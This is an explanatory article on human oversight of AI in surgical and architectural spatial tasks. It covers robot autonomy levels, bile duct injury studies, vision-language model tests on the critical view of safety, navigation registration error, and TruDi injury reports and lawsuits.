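# Human-in-the-loop systems for spatial tasks in surgery and architecture

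## Spatial tasks and the division of work between people and AI

Surgeons and architects now share some of their spatial work with artificial intelligence (AI). A spatial task depends on where things are, what shape they have, how they fit together or how to move among them. Surgery involves many such tasks. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review in *Frontiers in Science*, reduces a surgical procedure to an image and a manipulation. Building design also involves many spatial tasks, at the scale of rooms and stairs.

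A surgeon placing a screw in a vertebra must guide it through the pedicle, a narrow bridge of bone with the spinal cord or its nerves on one side, while seeing only the entry point. A surgeon removing a gallbladder must clip and cut the duct that drains it, but not the nearby duct that carries bile from the liver to the gut. Inflammation can make the two hard to tell apart. An architect planning an escape route must make sure people can get outside from every room within a permitted distance, through doors and stairs wide enough for all of them. Often the architect must also provide a second route in case fire blocks the first.

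These tasks are hard for different reasons. Surgeons largely agree on where the screw should go but have trouble placing it there. They find it harder to recognize the duct than to place the clip. The escape route can be designed in many acceptable ways, but a change that fixes one problem, such as widening a stair, tends to cause another elsewhere on the plan.

AI help comes in several forms. A position display shows the surgeon where the instrument is on a scan of the patient. An overlay marks anatomy or safe and unsafe zones with colour or outlines on the live surgical image. Under shared control, a computer combines the surgeon's input with its own to set the tool's motion. In a supervised step, the robot performs part of the operation itself while a person watches and can correct or stop it. A layout generator proposes arrangements of rooms or buildings from a brief, a boundary or a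 sketch.

### What the person in the loop does

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must choose, correct or approve an AI output before it takes effect, or can stop it while it does. These four jobs place different demands on the person.

An architect who picks one of twenty generated floor plans is choosing, and can do no better than the best of the twenty. A surgeon who shifts a proposed screw path by two millimetres is correcting, which takes more skill because it requires an idea of the right answer, not just a preference among options. Approving means accepting or rejecting a single output. It is the quickest of the four roles and probably the easiest to do badly, since a signature doesn't show whether anyone checked the output. A person who watches with the power to stop the system must notice an error and act before it causes harm, because the output is already taking effect.

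*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) describes a related list in a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body. The report rates a medical system by four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the execution. Choosing and approving are both kinds of selecting, and watching is monitoring. Correcting is not listed separately, presumably because a person who edits the machine's option has in effect generated a new one.

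The value of each job depends on the setting. During an operation, a decision may take seconds, tissue hides part of the anatomy, and a surgeon cannot undo a cut to a duct. A building design takes months and passes through many hands, and a wall is easy to move on the drawing until it is built. The power to stop therefore matters a great deal in surgery but rather little in design, which relies instead on approval, often by several people in turn.

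The contrast between surgery and architecture has exceptions. A robot that mills bone for a knee implant follows a plan that the surgeon approved beforehand, without time pressure, and bone keeps its shape, so this kind of surgery resembles design. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, 2021) calls planning for soft tissue an open challenge, because soft tissue is hard to model and because registration, the computation that aligns an earlier scan with the patient on the table, is less reliable there. The evidence is also uneven, since researchers have measured far more in surgery than in architecture.

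### Levels of autonomy

A common scale for surgical robots has six levels of automation. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Medical robotics*, noting that self-driving cars had defined levels and medical robots had none.

| Level | Who does what | Example from Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A teleoperated robot, even one that scales the surgeon's movements |
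| 1, robot assistance | The person keeps continuous control; the robot guides or helps | A virtual fixture, a software boundary or guide that resists or redirects the tool |
| 2, task autonomy | The person starts a task; the robot carries it out | The surgeon shows where a running suture should go, and the robot sews it |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The system generates strategies; the person selects or approves one | A powered leg prosthesis that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts itself |
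| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates under an attending surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robotic surgeon capable of everything a general surgeon does, which in 2017 was science fiction |

The surgeon's role changes most between Level 1 and Level 2. Up to Level 1, the surgeon steers throughout. From Level 2 on, the surgeon acts only at certain points, such as to start the task or to intervene, and at Level 3 the machine also helps make the plan. A layout generator does not really belong on this scale, since it moves nothing, but an architect who chooses among its proposals has much the same job as a surgeon at Level 3.

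In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues used a version of the scale to classify the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 records and identified 49 robots: 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. One of the Level 3 robots mills bone for knee and hip implants, another guides needles for prostate biopsies, and the third harvests hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at Level 3, came with clinical test data.

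Lee and colleagues reserve Level 0 for devices with no robot in them and put teleoperation at Level 1, so the 42 robots they count at Level 1 include both those that only copy the surgeon's hand and those that push back against it. On the 2017 scale, robots that only copy the hand would be at Level 0. A robot's level of autonomy also doesn't show whether it uses AI. Neither the FDA documents nor the maker's marketing for TSolution One, the bone-milling robot at Level 3, mentions machine learning, while Brainlab's Cirq, at Level 1, has machine-learning features. Lee and colleagues found machine learning in the FDA documents of two robots, and three more companies advertised AI or machine learning that their robots' FDA documents did not mention.

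Other authors apply the levels so differently that a number alone means little. Attanasio and colleagues put the commercial platforms at Level 0. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at Level 4, although Lee and colleagues put the same kind of work at Level 3. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026), an opinion column for the American College of Surgeons, states that robot-assisted surgery has reached Level 4 and mentions gallbladder removals by an AI-trained robot. Jacobs may mean SRT-H, a 2025 research robot that operated on pig organs outside the body and is far from being a cleared product. Comparing his claim with the 2024 count does not show that the field climbed a level in two years.

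The additions since 2023 include several more machines near the bottom of the scale. MedTech Dive reported in December 2025 that the FDA had cleared Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus, which surgeons control from a console. Versius Plus is for gallbladder removal (Law, 2025, *FDA clears CMR Surgical's Versius Plus robot*). A newer arm from the Canadian company Revolve Surgical also works under the surgeon's direct control (MassRobotics, *Revolve Surgical wins FDA clearance for surgical robot*).

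The more interesting change is in who controls the camera. Moon Surgical's Maestro, which the FDA cleared in June 2024, has a function called ScoPilot that makes the camera follow whichever instrument tip the surgeon picks, according to the company's account in the trade outlet Surgical Robotics Technology. Lee and colleagues put an earlier robot with automated camera control at Level 2, and ScoPilot would plausibly be Level 2 as well. The outlet also reports that the FDA has since cleared a plan that lets the company release updated versions of ScoPilot more efficiently. These few clearances are not enough to update the proportions of robots at each level, which may have changed.

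### Teleoperation

In teleoperation, a person at a console, near or far, directly controls a robot, and the machine makes no decisions. The standard example is Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot, which Jacobs says has been used in more than 12 million procedures. The surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table, watches through a camera inside the patient and moves a pair of handles. Instruments on robotic arms at the bedside copy these movements. Attanasio and colleagues call this transparent teleoperation and point out that, because the machine makes no decisions, Intuitive can argue that the surgeon is wholly responsible unless the equipment fails.

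In teleoperation, software between the surgeon's hands and the instruments can scale down hand movements or filter out tremor. Yang and colleagues still put a robot with motion scaling at Level 0, because the instrument makes the motion the surgeon intended. A rough test is whether the instruments stop when the surgeon's hands stop, as they do in teleoperation.

A surgeon can still control every movement from a distance. Jacobs mentions a surgeon in London who did so while removing a prostate from a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away. But distance may create demand for autonomy, because a robot needs some way to handle a slow or broken connection by itself. Attanasio and colleagues give this as a reason to develop autonomy.

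In July 2026 engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego reported that humanoid robots had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) states that a senior surgeon worked the console in both operations and a second surgeon or a clinical fellow assisted at the bedside. Doctors were therefore present, contrary to the headline of Curl (2026), *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*. The line beneath that headline did state that doctors controlled the robots remotely.

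The engineering shows how much a machine can compute without deciding anything. Keyhole instruments enter the abdomen through a port, and the shaft has to pivot at that port without dragging on it. The da Vinci's arms hold the pivot mechanically. The humanoid grips hand instruments made for people, so it has to find the pivot by calculation. Its head camera locates the port from printed markers before the operation begins. The surgeon's handles then give a target for the instrument's tip, and a solver looks for a position of the robot's wrist that would put the tip there with the shaft still running through the port. Leaving aside the bend at the instrument's end, the geometry is that of a lever:

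tip = handle + (*l*₁ / *l*₀) × (port − handle)

Here *l*₀ and *l*₁ are the distances from the handle joint to the port and to the tip, respectively. When the tip is inside the body, *l*₁ is always larger than *l*₀, so a small error in locating the port is magnified at the tip. The loop takes about 24 milliseconds, and the robot does not choose where the tip should go at any point in it.

The humanoid also performs worse than a purpose-built surgical robot. Liang and colleagues measured a lag of about 156 milliseconds between the surgeon's hand and the robot's, slightly above the 150 that earlier researchers considered desirable. The instrument tip strayed 1.3 millimetres from a straight line and 10.4 from a circle 80 millimetres across, compared with roughly 1 millimetre of positional error for clinical robots. Thirteen junior and senior surgeons then did a standard training exercise in which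 they moved pegs across a board and back. They averaged 118 seconds on a da Vinci Xi, 560 on the humanoid and 878 by hand. The comparison with the da Vinci is more useful than the one with hand work, where the average may be unreliable because the exercise normally has a limit of 300 seconds and the participants had about five minutes to practise with the instruments.

UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, the university's own account, is more favorable and quotes the surgeon Shanglei Liu, a senior author of the study, as saying that the humanoid is just as precise as an existing surgical robot. The results of a simpler ring-moving exercise partly support his claim, with nearly equal error scores (4.53 for the humanoid, 4.59 for a research version of the da Vinci), but those of the peg exercise count against it. The university's account also says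 that two humanoids performed the second operation side by side. According to Liang and colleagues, a second humanoid briefly held the camera and some tissue in the first operation, and a person did most of the assisting in both.

Humans made the decision to clip the duct, which is what makes gallbladder surgery dangerous, and carried it out. The surgeon identified the duct, and the team withdrew one robotic arm and placed the clips by ordinary keyhole surgery because no clip applier fitted the robot. The team completed both operations without switching to conventional methods, with a small bile spill and some bleeding in the second. They had to recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. Four of the staff who had worked with the robot rated its readiness for the clinic at 2.5 out of 5.

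All of this is Level 0 on the 2017 scale. Michael Yip, another senior author, told the university that an autonomous surgical assistant is one of the group's goals. *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho and nine co-authors, 2026) claims feasibility for the humanoid's form, but lists autonomous diagnostic scoping, in which the robot would handle the camera examination itself, among future opportunities.

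## Where human and AI spatial judgement goes wrong

A flat image does not fully determine the shape of a scene. A small object near the camera and a large one farther away can fill the same patch of the screen, and whatever lies behind something else is hidden. People resolve this with cues such as shading, overlap and how things shift when the viewpoint moves. They also make assumptions about what is probably there, usually without knowing it. Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003), in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, illustrate this with the Kanizsa triangle, in which three black discs with wedges missing make most people see a bright white triangle that nobody drew, even when they know it is an illusion.

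Keyhole surgery takes away several of the usual cues. *Two Case Reports of Biliary Tract Injuries during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2011) lists a two-dimensional picture, no chance to feel the tissue by hand, a low and slanting approach to the bile duct, and a field of view that shrinks during heavy bleeding. Way and colleagues think the loss of touch matters most, because a hand can feel the edges of a gallbladder hidden by other tissue, but their cases do not test that ranking.

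Architects also work from partial views. A floor plan is a horizontal slice through a building and a section is a vertical one, so a stair that looks fine on the plan may have a beam at head height that only the section shows. The reader has to combine the two drawings mentally. An architect who is unsure can draw another section or rotate a digital model, but a surgeon often has to cut or move tissue to get a second view.

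Experience helps because much of expert perception is matching what is on the screen to a remembered picture of the anatomy, and practice makes the match faster and more accurate. When keyhole gallbladder surgery was new, surgeons injured the bile duct more often in their first dozen operations than later on. *Two Case Reports* still calls this learning curve the most important factor in such injuries. Way and colleagues thought it mattered much less by 2003, because trainees were learning the operation under supervision. Surgeons who have done hundreds of these operations still cause the injury. Their experience also gives them a strong expectation of what the next gallbladder will look like, and an unusual one can happen to match it.

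### The study of 252 bile duct injuries

To remove a gallbladder, the surgeon cuts the cystic duct. This duct joins the one from the liver to form the common bile duct, which leads to the gut.

Way and colleagues analysed 252 operations in which a surgeon had seriously injured one of the ducts that should have stayed intact. They took the surgeon's own account, often dictated before anyone suspected an injury, from other hospitals' records. To compare what the surgeon believed with what was actually there, they checked this account against X-rays, what later surgeons found during the repair and, in 22 cases, unedited video of the original operation.

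They sorted the errors into three kinds. An error counted as misperception if the surgeon deliberately cut one duct believing it was another, or damaged an unseen duct believing it was a safe distance away. It counted as a fault of knowledge or decision-making if the surgeon departed from the accepted way of doing the operation, or should not have attempted keyhole surgery on that patient. It counted as a fault of skill if the surgeon's work was clumsy, such as accidentally burning a duct already identified. Misperception was the primary cause in 97% of cases and poor skill in 3%. Faults of knowledge or decision-making contributed to some injuries but were never the primary cause.

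In the most common pattern, which made up 61% of the cases, the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct, cut it on purpose and removed a piece of it along with the gallbladder. Adhesions, bands of scar-like tissue, held the neck of the gallbladder against the common duct and hid the cystic duct. The common duct then seemed to run straight into the gallbladder, as the cystic duct normally does. In the thirteen videos that show this pattern, the illusion grew stronger as the surgeon worked, because the common duct moved with the gallbladder once it was free of the surrounding tissue. In six cases the surgeon was pulling the gallbladder towards the patient's head instead of to the side, which brought the two ducts into line.

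In 188 operations (75%), the surgeons finished without suspecting an injury. They recognized the other 64 injuries during the operation, but only 15 of them early enough to limit the damage. The videos contain clues that are easy to see in hindsight, such as clips made for the narrow cystic duct that did not reach all the way across the wider common duct. In eight videos the upper part of the duct from the liver was visible, and the surgeon spotted it in four. Way and colleagues found nothing on the recordings to explain why only those four surgeons saw it.

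In their written reports, surgeons explained the clues away. Those who were sure they had found the cystic duct and then came across another duct usually recorded it as an "accessory" duct, a harmless variation. This is confirmation bias, which Stewart and Way describe in *Influence of Confirmation Bias on Intra-Operative Identification of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* as noticing what confirms a belief and ignoring what contradicts it.

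The study's X-ray results matter most for AI. During some operations the surgeon injects dye into the ducts and takes an X-ray, called a cholangiogram, which shows the anatomy independently of the camera view. Surgeons took 60 cholangiograms routinely, and 43 of these showed the injury. They read nine of those 43 correctly. In 28 they overlooked the signs, such as dye that failed to reach the ducts in the liver, and in six they accepted the image as normal although the tube was in the wrong duct. When surgeons took the X-ray because they already suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because surgeons probably become suspicious where the signs are plainest. Still, surgeons who had no doubts beforehand rarely changed their minds after seeing an independent picture of the ducts. A wider view did not help much either. Surgeons switched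 to open surgery in 33 cases because it was hard to see, and discovered the injury in only six.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the study's definitions. The study classifies a surgeon who damaged an unseen duct as having misperceived the distance, although another reader might blame the technique that left the duct covered. Way and colleagues say that the surgeons in the videos dissected the tissue cleanly but, in retrospect, incompletely. The study also has no comparison group of operations that went well, so it cannot show how often surgeons experience the same illusion but recognise it in time. The finding that surgeons deliberately cut the wrong duct, believing it to be the right one, is better supported, because in many cases their own reports, the findings at repair and sometimes the video agree.

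Later papers do not always report the study accurately. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* (2023) attributes the illusion mainly to anatomy altered by scarring, inflammation and natural variation. In the original study, the most common pattern involved adhesions, but its videos showed no extensive inflammation masking the ducts, and in 57 of the 252 cases the surgeon's report mentioned nothing unusual. Some of the dangerous gallbladders looked ordinary, so a surgeon who asks for help only when an operation looks difficult would not have asked in those cases.

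### The critical view of safety

The main safeguard against cutting the wrong duct is older than the study. In 1995 Strasberg and two colleagues, who had found that most bile duct injuries came from mistaking one duct for another, described what surgeons now call the critical view of safety. *Cholec80-CVS* (2023), which presents a dataset for training AI on this check, describes it as a way to identify the structures correctly before removing the gallbladder. The surgeon should cut nothing until three conditions hold, which You, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Sum-of-Checks*, state as follows:

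- Two tubular structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder. (They should be the cystic duct and the artery that supplies the gallbladder.)
- The surgeon has cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the space between the cystic duct, the duct from the liver and the liver itself.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver.

A surgeon who relies on recognition checks whether a duct looks like the cystic duct, but in the common pattern of injury, the wrong duct did look like it. The critical view requires the surgeon to uncover enough to rule out any other structure. In the videos of that pattern, the surgeons had never opened the layer of tissue between the common duct and the gallbladder. Opening it would probably have revealed the mistake.

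But the person who judges whether the view is complete is usually the person who may have misread the anatomy. The surgeons in the common pattern thought they were working in the triangle when they were on the far side of the common duct, and someone with that belief could in principle declare the wrong space clear. This may be why *Safety culture in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Visconti-Lopez, 2026) recommends not only the critical view but also a formal pause before cutting and, in difficult cases, prompt advice from another expert.

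It is hard to say how many injuries the critical view has prevented. Way and colleagues estimated one bile duct injury per 1,000 operations. A September 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, puts major injuries at 1.5 to 3.6 per 1,000, and *When Critical View of Safety Fails* gives 3 to 7, about three times the rate in open surgery. These estimates count different things, so the higher figures do not show that surgery has become more dangerous, but they don't suggest much improvement either. *Cholec80-CVS* describes the rate as constant over 30 years. Hugh had already noted in *Psychology and Heuristics of Cholecystectomy Related Bile Duct Injury* (2008) that the many suggested ways to prevent injuries had little visible effect on published rates.

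One explanation is that surgeons endorse the check more often than they complete it. Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri (2026) report in *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* that few operations attain the critical view and that written operation reports are inaccurate. A low completion rate would keep injuries up even if the check works very well when done. A randomized trial could settle the question, but Visconti-Lopez points out that such trials are difficult because the injury is rare. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 31,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3 to 1.5 injuries per 1,000.

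### General AI models on surgical images

Vision-language models take in pictures and text and answer in words. General-purpose ones, such as those behind popular chatbots, learn from a wide range of material. Researchers test the models' spatial abilities by asking how far apart two objects are, how a scene would look from another position, what lies behind an obstacle, or whether two shapes are the same one rotated. Gallbladder surgery combines several of these tasks. The surgeon must judge the distance to a hidden duct and work out whether the gallbladder's neck is hiding a second duct. The tissue also changes shape when pulled, unlike the rigid blocks in a typical rotation test.

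You et al. tested three general models on the critical view, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The test images were 791 still frames from Endoscapes2023, an expert-labelled collection of gallbladder images. For each frame, the model had to judge whether each of the three conditions held. The researchers asked directly, asked the model to reason in steps, or had it pose and answer its own sub-questions. They tried each method with and without four worked examples.

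They then tried a checklist that they had written with surgeons. It splits each condition into smaller yes-or-no checks, for example whether liver tissue is visible in the triangle. The score for a condition is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*r*ₘ

Each *r* is 1 if the model outputs yes for that check and 0 if it outputs no or uncertain. The weights *w*, which the surgeons helped to set, add up to 1. In one frame where the surgeon had cleared the triangle, the weighted checks added up to 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5, so the model's answer was correct. Anyone who doubts the result can look up which checks produced it.

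| Model | Direct question | Best result without the checklist | Checklist with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.7 | 33.1 | 36.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.9 | 29.8 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.9 | 32.9 | 37.0 |

The figures are mean average precision, averaged over the three conditions. This measure is higher when the model ranks frames that meet a condition above those that don't. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores roughly the percentage of frames that meet the condition. A score of 37 is a long way from a ranking that a surgeon could rely on, but it does not mean that the model was right 37% of the time. You et al. give no human score on the same frames, so the size of the gap between models and surgeons is unknown.

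The checklist raised every model's score by about four points, but only when combined with the examples. With the checklist alone, GPT-4.1 mini scored 30.5, lower than the 32.6 it reached by reasoning freely. The examples had to be carefully chosen, clear cases from the same collection of images, because randomly picked ones did not give reliable results. A hospital with different cameras or patients might need its own set of examples.

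The models' errors were concentrated in judgements about anatomy. All three models were consistent on checks such as whether the camera exposure was good or an instrument blocked the view, though a surgeon hardly needs help to notice a blocked view. They were much more variable on checks that required them to identify structures or relate them in space. They also did better on whether the gallbladder was free of the liver (47 to 49 with the checklist) than on the two conditions that concern the ducts more directly (24 to 34), although part of that difference may come from how often each condition holds in the frames.

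OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better. Their greater general ability isn't enough reason to expect this, though, because GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, scored practically the same as Claude Opus 4.5, which is far more capable at most other work.

Rewording the prompt might also make a model's account of an operation sound more expert without making its judgement of the anatomy more reliable. A listener who judges the account by how expert it sounds would then trust it more for no good reason.

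Consistency is not a reliable guide either, because a model can give the same score every time and still miss what the rating is for. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably*, Mushtaq, Alsafi and Brady (2026) had five trainee eye surgeons each close a standard wound in pig tissue before and after a course, and asked general models to rate photographs of the stitching. The models gave repeatable scores but failed to detect the improvement after training. The study was a small pilot, with only ten wounds.

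### Narrow models

A narrow model learns one task from one kind of material, such as outlining the ducts in gallbladder videos or arranging rooms in apartment plans. It can't discuss its answer, but it often does its task better than a general model. Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room* describes a study in which YOLOv12-m, a specialized model, identified surgical equipment better than every general vision-language model tested. YOLOv12-m had 26 million parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), while the general models had billions. Metal instruments have sharper edges than inflamed tissue, so the result may not carry over to anatomy.

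Narrow models' results on the critical view look much better than those of general models. *The digital scalpel* (2026) describes a series of planned gallbladder removals in which an AI system agreed with expert assessors on the view in every case. In another study, a model running on live video agreed with the operating surgeons whenever they achieved the view. It also did not confirm the view in any case where inflammation or distorted anatomy made it impossible.

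*The digital scalpel* treats these results cautiously because nearly all come from single hospitals and from planned operations with little inflammation, where a good surgeon least needs help. Withholding confirmation in the difficult cases was the safe response, but a model could respond the same way without locating the ducts, because it found no familiar pattern.

*The digital scalpel* predicts that these models will fail most often on inflamed and scarred gallbladders, which it says account for most bile duct injuries. The videos that Way and colleagues studied suggest that the models may also fail when the gallbladder looks normal but its neck hides the cystic duct. If injuries happen about once in 1,000 operations, a training set of 300 operations has roughly a three in four chance of containing none. The experts who label the images work from the same flat pictures as the surgeon and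 can fall for the same illusion, which the model would then learn as the correct answer.

### Why it matters which cases each gets wrong

Whether an AI system can help correct a surgeon's errors depends on which cases it gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a surgeon has to decide in 100 difficult operations whether a certain duct is the cystic duct, and would be wrong in 10 of them, while an AI system would be wrong in 20. If the surgeon's 10 errors all fall among the AI's 20, the AI never corrects the surgeon. If the errors are unrelated, the AI will be right in about eight of the 10 cases the surgeon gets wrong.

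Even then, the surgeon has to know when to defer to the AI. If their errors are unrelated, the two disagree in about 26 operations, with the AI right in eight and the surgeon right in 18. A surgeon who always defers to the AI makes 20 errors instead of 10, and one who never defers gains nothing from it. The pair does better than the surgeon alone only if something helps the surgeon tell when the AI is right, such as a reason to take another X-ray or clear more tissue before cutting.

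Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a society of American surgeons, that AI systems can make mistakes with high confidence, and that these mistakes are less regular and predictable than human ones. Irregular errors are less likely to coincide with the surgeon's, which tend to follow a few familiar patterns. But they are also harder to anticipate, so a surgeon can't easily learn when to distrust the system.

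The white paper also warns that surgeons may pay attention to AI output that supports what they already think and discount output that doesn't, comparing this to the perceptual errors in the 2003 study. Surgeons misread 34 of the 43 routine X-rays that showed an injury, which supports this concern. An AI warning might work better than an X-ray because it can name the problem and appear before the cut. To find out, researchers would have to test surgeons and AI together on cases that surgeons are known to misread. A model that flagged the common duct in half of the 13 videos of the common pattern, early enough for the surgeon to stop and look again, could be more useful than one that agrees with experts on every easy case.

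## Surgical navigation: showing the surgeon where the instrument is

Surgeons call a position display a navigation system. They still make every movement themselves, guided partly by a marker on a screen. They use navigation mainly around bone, in the spine, skull and sinuses, because bone keeps the shape it had in the scan.

The sinuses are air-filled spaces in the skull, and in places only a thin sheet of bone separates them from the eyes or the brain. The carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain, run along the side walls of the deepest sinus, the sphenoid. The surgeon works through the nostril with a narrow camera, and swelling or earlier surgery can hide or remove the usual landmarks.

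### From the scan to the screen

A typical example is the TruDi Navigation System, which the Johnson & Johnson company Acclarent launched in 2018 for ear, nose and throat surgery. Before the operation, the patient has a CT scan, a stack of X-ray slices that a computer assembles into a three-dimensional picture. Software can then segment the scan, which means labelling each part as eye, brain, bone and so on.

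Machine learning is used at this step. Acclarent (2021) announced two AI functions for TruDi in a press release. TruSeg automatically labels structures such as the eyes and brain, so the system can alert the surgeon when a tracked instrument comes close to one. TruPath calculates the shortest valid path that doesn't cross bone. Once the software has a map of the bone, finding the shortest path doesn't require machine learning, but any mistake in the map carries over into the path.

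So far, every position is a position in the scan. For registration, the surgeon touches points on the patient's face with a probe, and software calculates how to turn and shift the scan so that the same points line up. Because the skull is rigid, one rotation and one translation are enough, as Vanderbilt University's *Intro to Fiducial Registration* illustrates. A formula gives the best fit directly, without any learning.

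The system then tracks the instrument. According to the FDA clearance summary for TruDi's third version, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, a pad generates a magnetic field that induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and software calculates the tip's position from that current. A tracker on the patient's forehead lets the system correct for head movement. The summary does not mention machine learning as part of the tracking.

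The screen shows the instrument's tip as an icon on the scan and updates it ten times a second. A tool moving at 20 millimetres a second travels 2 millimetres between updates, so the surgeon has to slow down for a good reading. The surgeon also has to remember that the scan is old and still shows bone removed half an hour ago. The icon looks equally sharp whether its position is right or 5 millimetres off.

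TruDi's accuracy specification is 2 millimetres root mean square (the square root of the average squared error), so individual errors can be larger. If errors follow the usual bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, a system that just meets the specification will be off by more than 3 millimetres about 8% of the time. The third version did better in tests. Its tracking differed from a highly accurate robot's readings by 0.55 millimetres, and its error was 1.2 millimetres in a simulated operation that included registration. Registration therefore probably adds more error than tracking does.

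### Why a good fit at the markers is not enough

Engineers call the points used for registration fiducials, or markers, whether they are stickers, screws or features of the face. The system never locates a marker perfectly, and the distance by which it misses is the fiducial localization error (FLE). What matters to the patient is the target registration error (TRE), the distance between where the system places a point in the body and where that point really is. Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, derived an approximate expression that connects the two:

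⟨TRE²⟩ ≈ (⟨FLE²⟩ / *N*) × [1 + ⅓ (*d*₁²/*f*₁² + *d*₂²/*f*₂² + *d*₃²/*f*₃²)]

The angle brackets indicate an average over many registrations, and *N* is the number of markers. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 label the principal axes of the marker arrangement, which cross at right angles at its centre. For each axis, *d* is the target's distance from the axis and *f* is the markers' root-mean-square distance from it.

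Suppose there are four markers and the FLE is 1 millimetre. At the centre of the markers every *d* is zero, so the mean squared error is ¼ and the typical error is 0.5 millimetres. Where *d* is twice *f* on every axis, the bracket is 5 and the typical error is about 1.1 millimetres. Where *d* is four times *f*, the bracket is 17 and the error is about 2.1 millimetres.

The error grows with distance from the markers because a small mistake in rotation moves distant points more. If the software turns the scan one degree too far, a point 80 millimetres from the centre of the markers moves by 1.4 millimetres. Spreading the four markers twice as wide would cut the 2.1-millimetre error to 1.1, about as much as using sixteen markers instead of four. This error is a problem in sinus surgery because the sphenoid sinus is several centimetres behind the face.

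After registration, software can calculate how far apart the matched markers still are. A small gap means the fit is good at the markers, but not necessarily at the target. If all the markers are on skin that has slid 3 millimetres over the skull since the scan, the software can line them up perfectly and still be 3 millimetres off at every point inside the skull.

Random errors can mislead in a similar way. A marker far from the others strongly affects the rotation, so the best fit tends to leave only a small gap at that marker, even when the system has located it wrongly. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that, for this reason, accuracy is generally worst near the markers that line up best.

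In *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, Fitzpatrick (2009) went further, concluding from computer simulations that the fit at the markers gives no information about the true accuracy for a particular patient, and that surgeons should stop using it to judge a registration. This conclusion applies to random errors of the kind the theory assumes, so a very poor fit can still reveal a mistake such as two markers entered in the wrong order.

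The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally large at every marker and equally likely in every direction. West and Fitzpatrick (2000), in *Point-based rigid registration*, checked the theory against clinical data and found that it predicted the observed errors well, although the predicted and observed distributions looked different. Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick (2010), in *General Approach to First-Order Error Prediction in Rigid Point Registration*, extended the method to errors that vary from marker to marker and with direction. This better describes points on a face, which are harder to locate precisely than screws in bone. Neither version covers the sliding skin, where the errors are not independent.

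### The TruDi reports and lawsuits

According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury in the about three years that TruDi was on the market without AI. After Acclarent added AI, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

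According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most cases the navigation system allegedly showed the instrument in the wrong place. Cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, leaked from one patient's nose. In another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after an injury to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. The surgeon Marc Dean had operated on both, using a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. The first was Erin Ralph, whom he operated on on 23 June 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026). Her suit alleges that TruDi misdirected Dean and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a blood clot. A fundraising page for her states that she spent five days in intensive care and had a section of her skull removed to give her brain room to swell.

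The second patient, Donna Fernihough, had her operation on 19 May 2023, according to the AI Incident Database. Her suit alleges that a carotid artery "blew" during the procedure, and she had a stroke the same day. The suit also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi as a marketing tool, that Dean warned of unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations in either suit, and a court order protects the material behind some of them.

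Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. The FDA summary for the second version, also on Innolitics, lists Biosense Webster (Israel) as the manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Dean, who is probably the best witness to what the screen showed, received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer told Reuters he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

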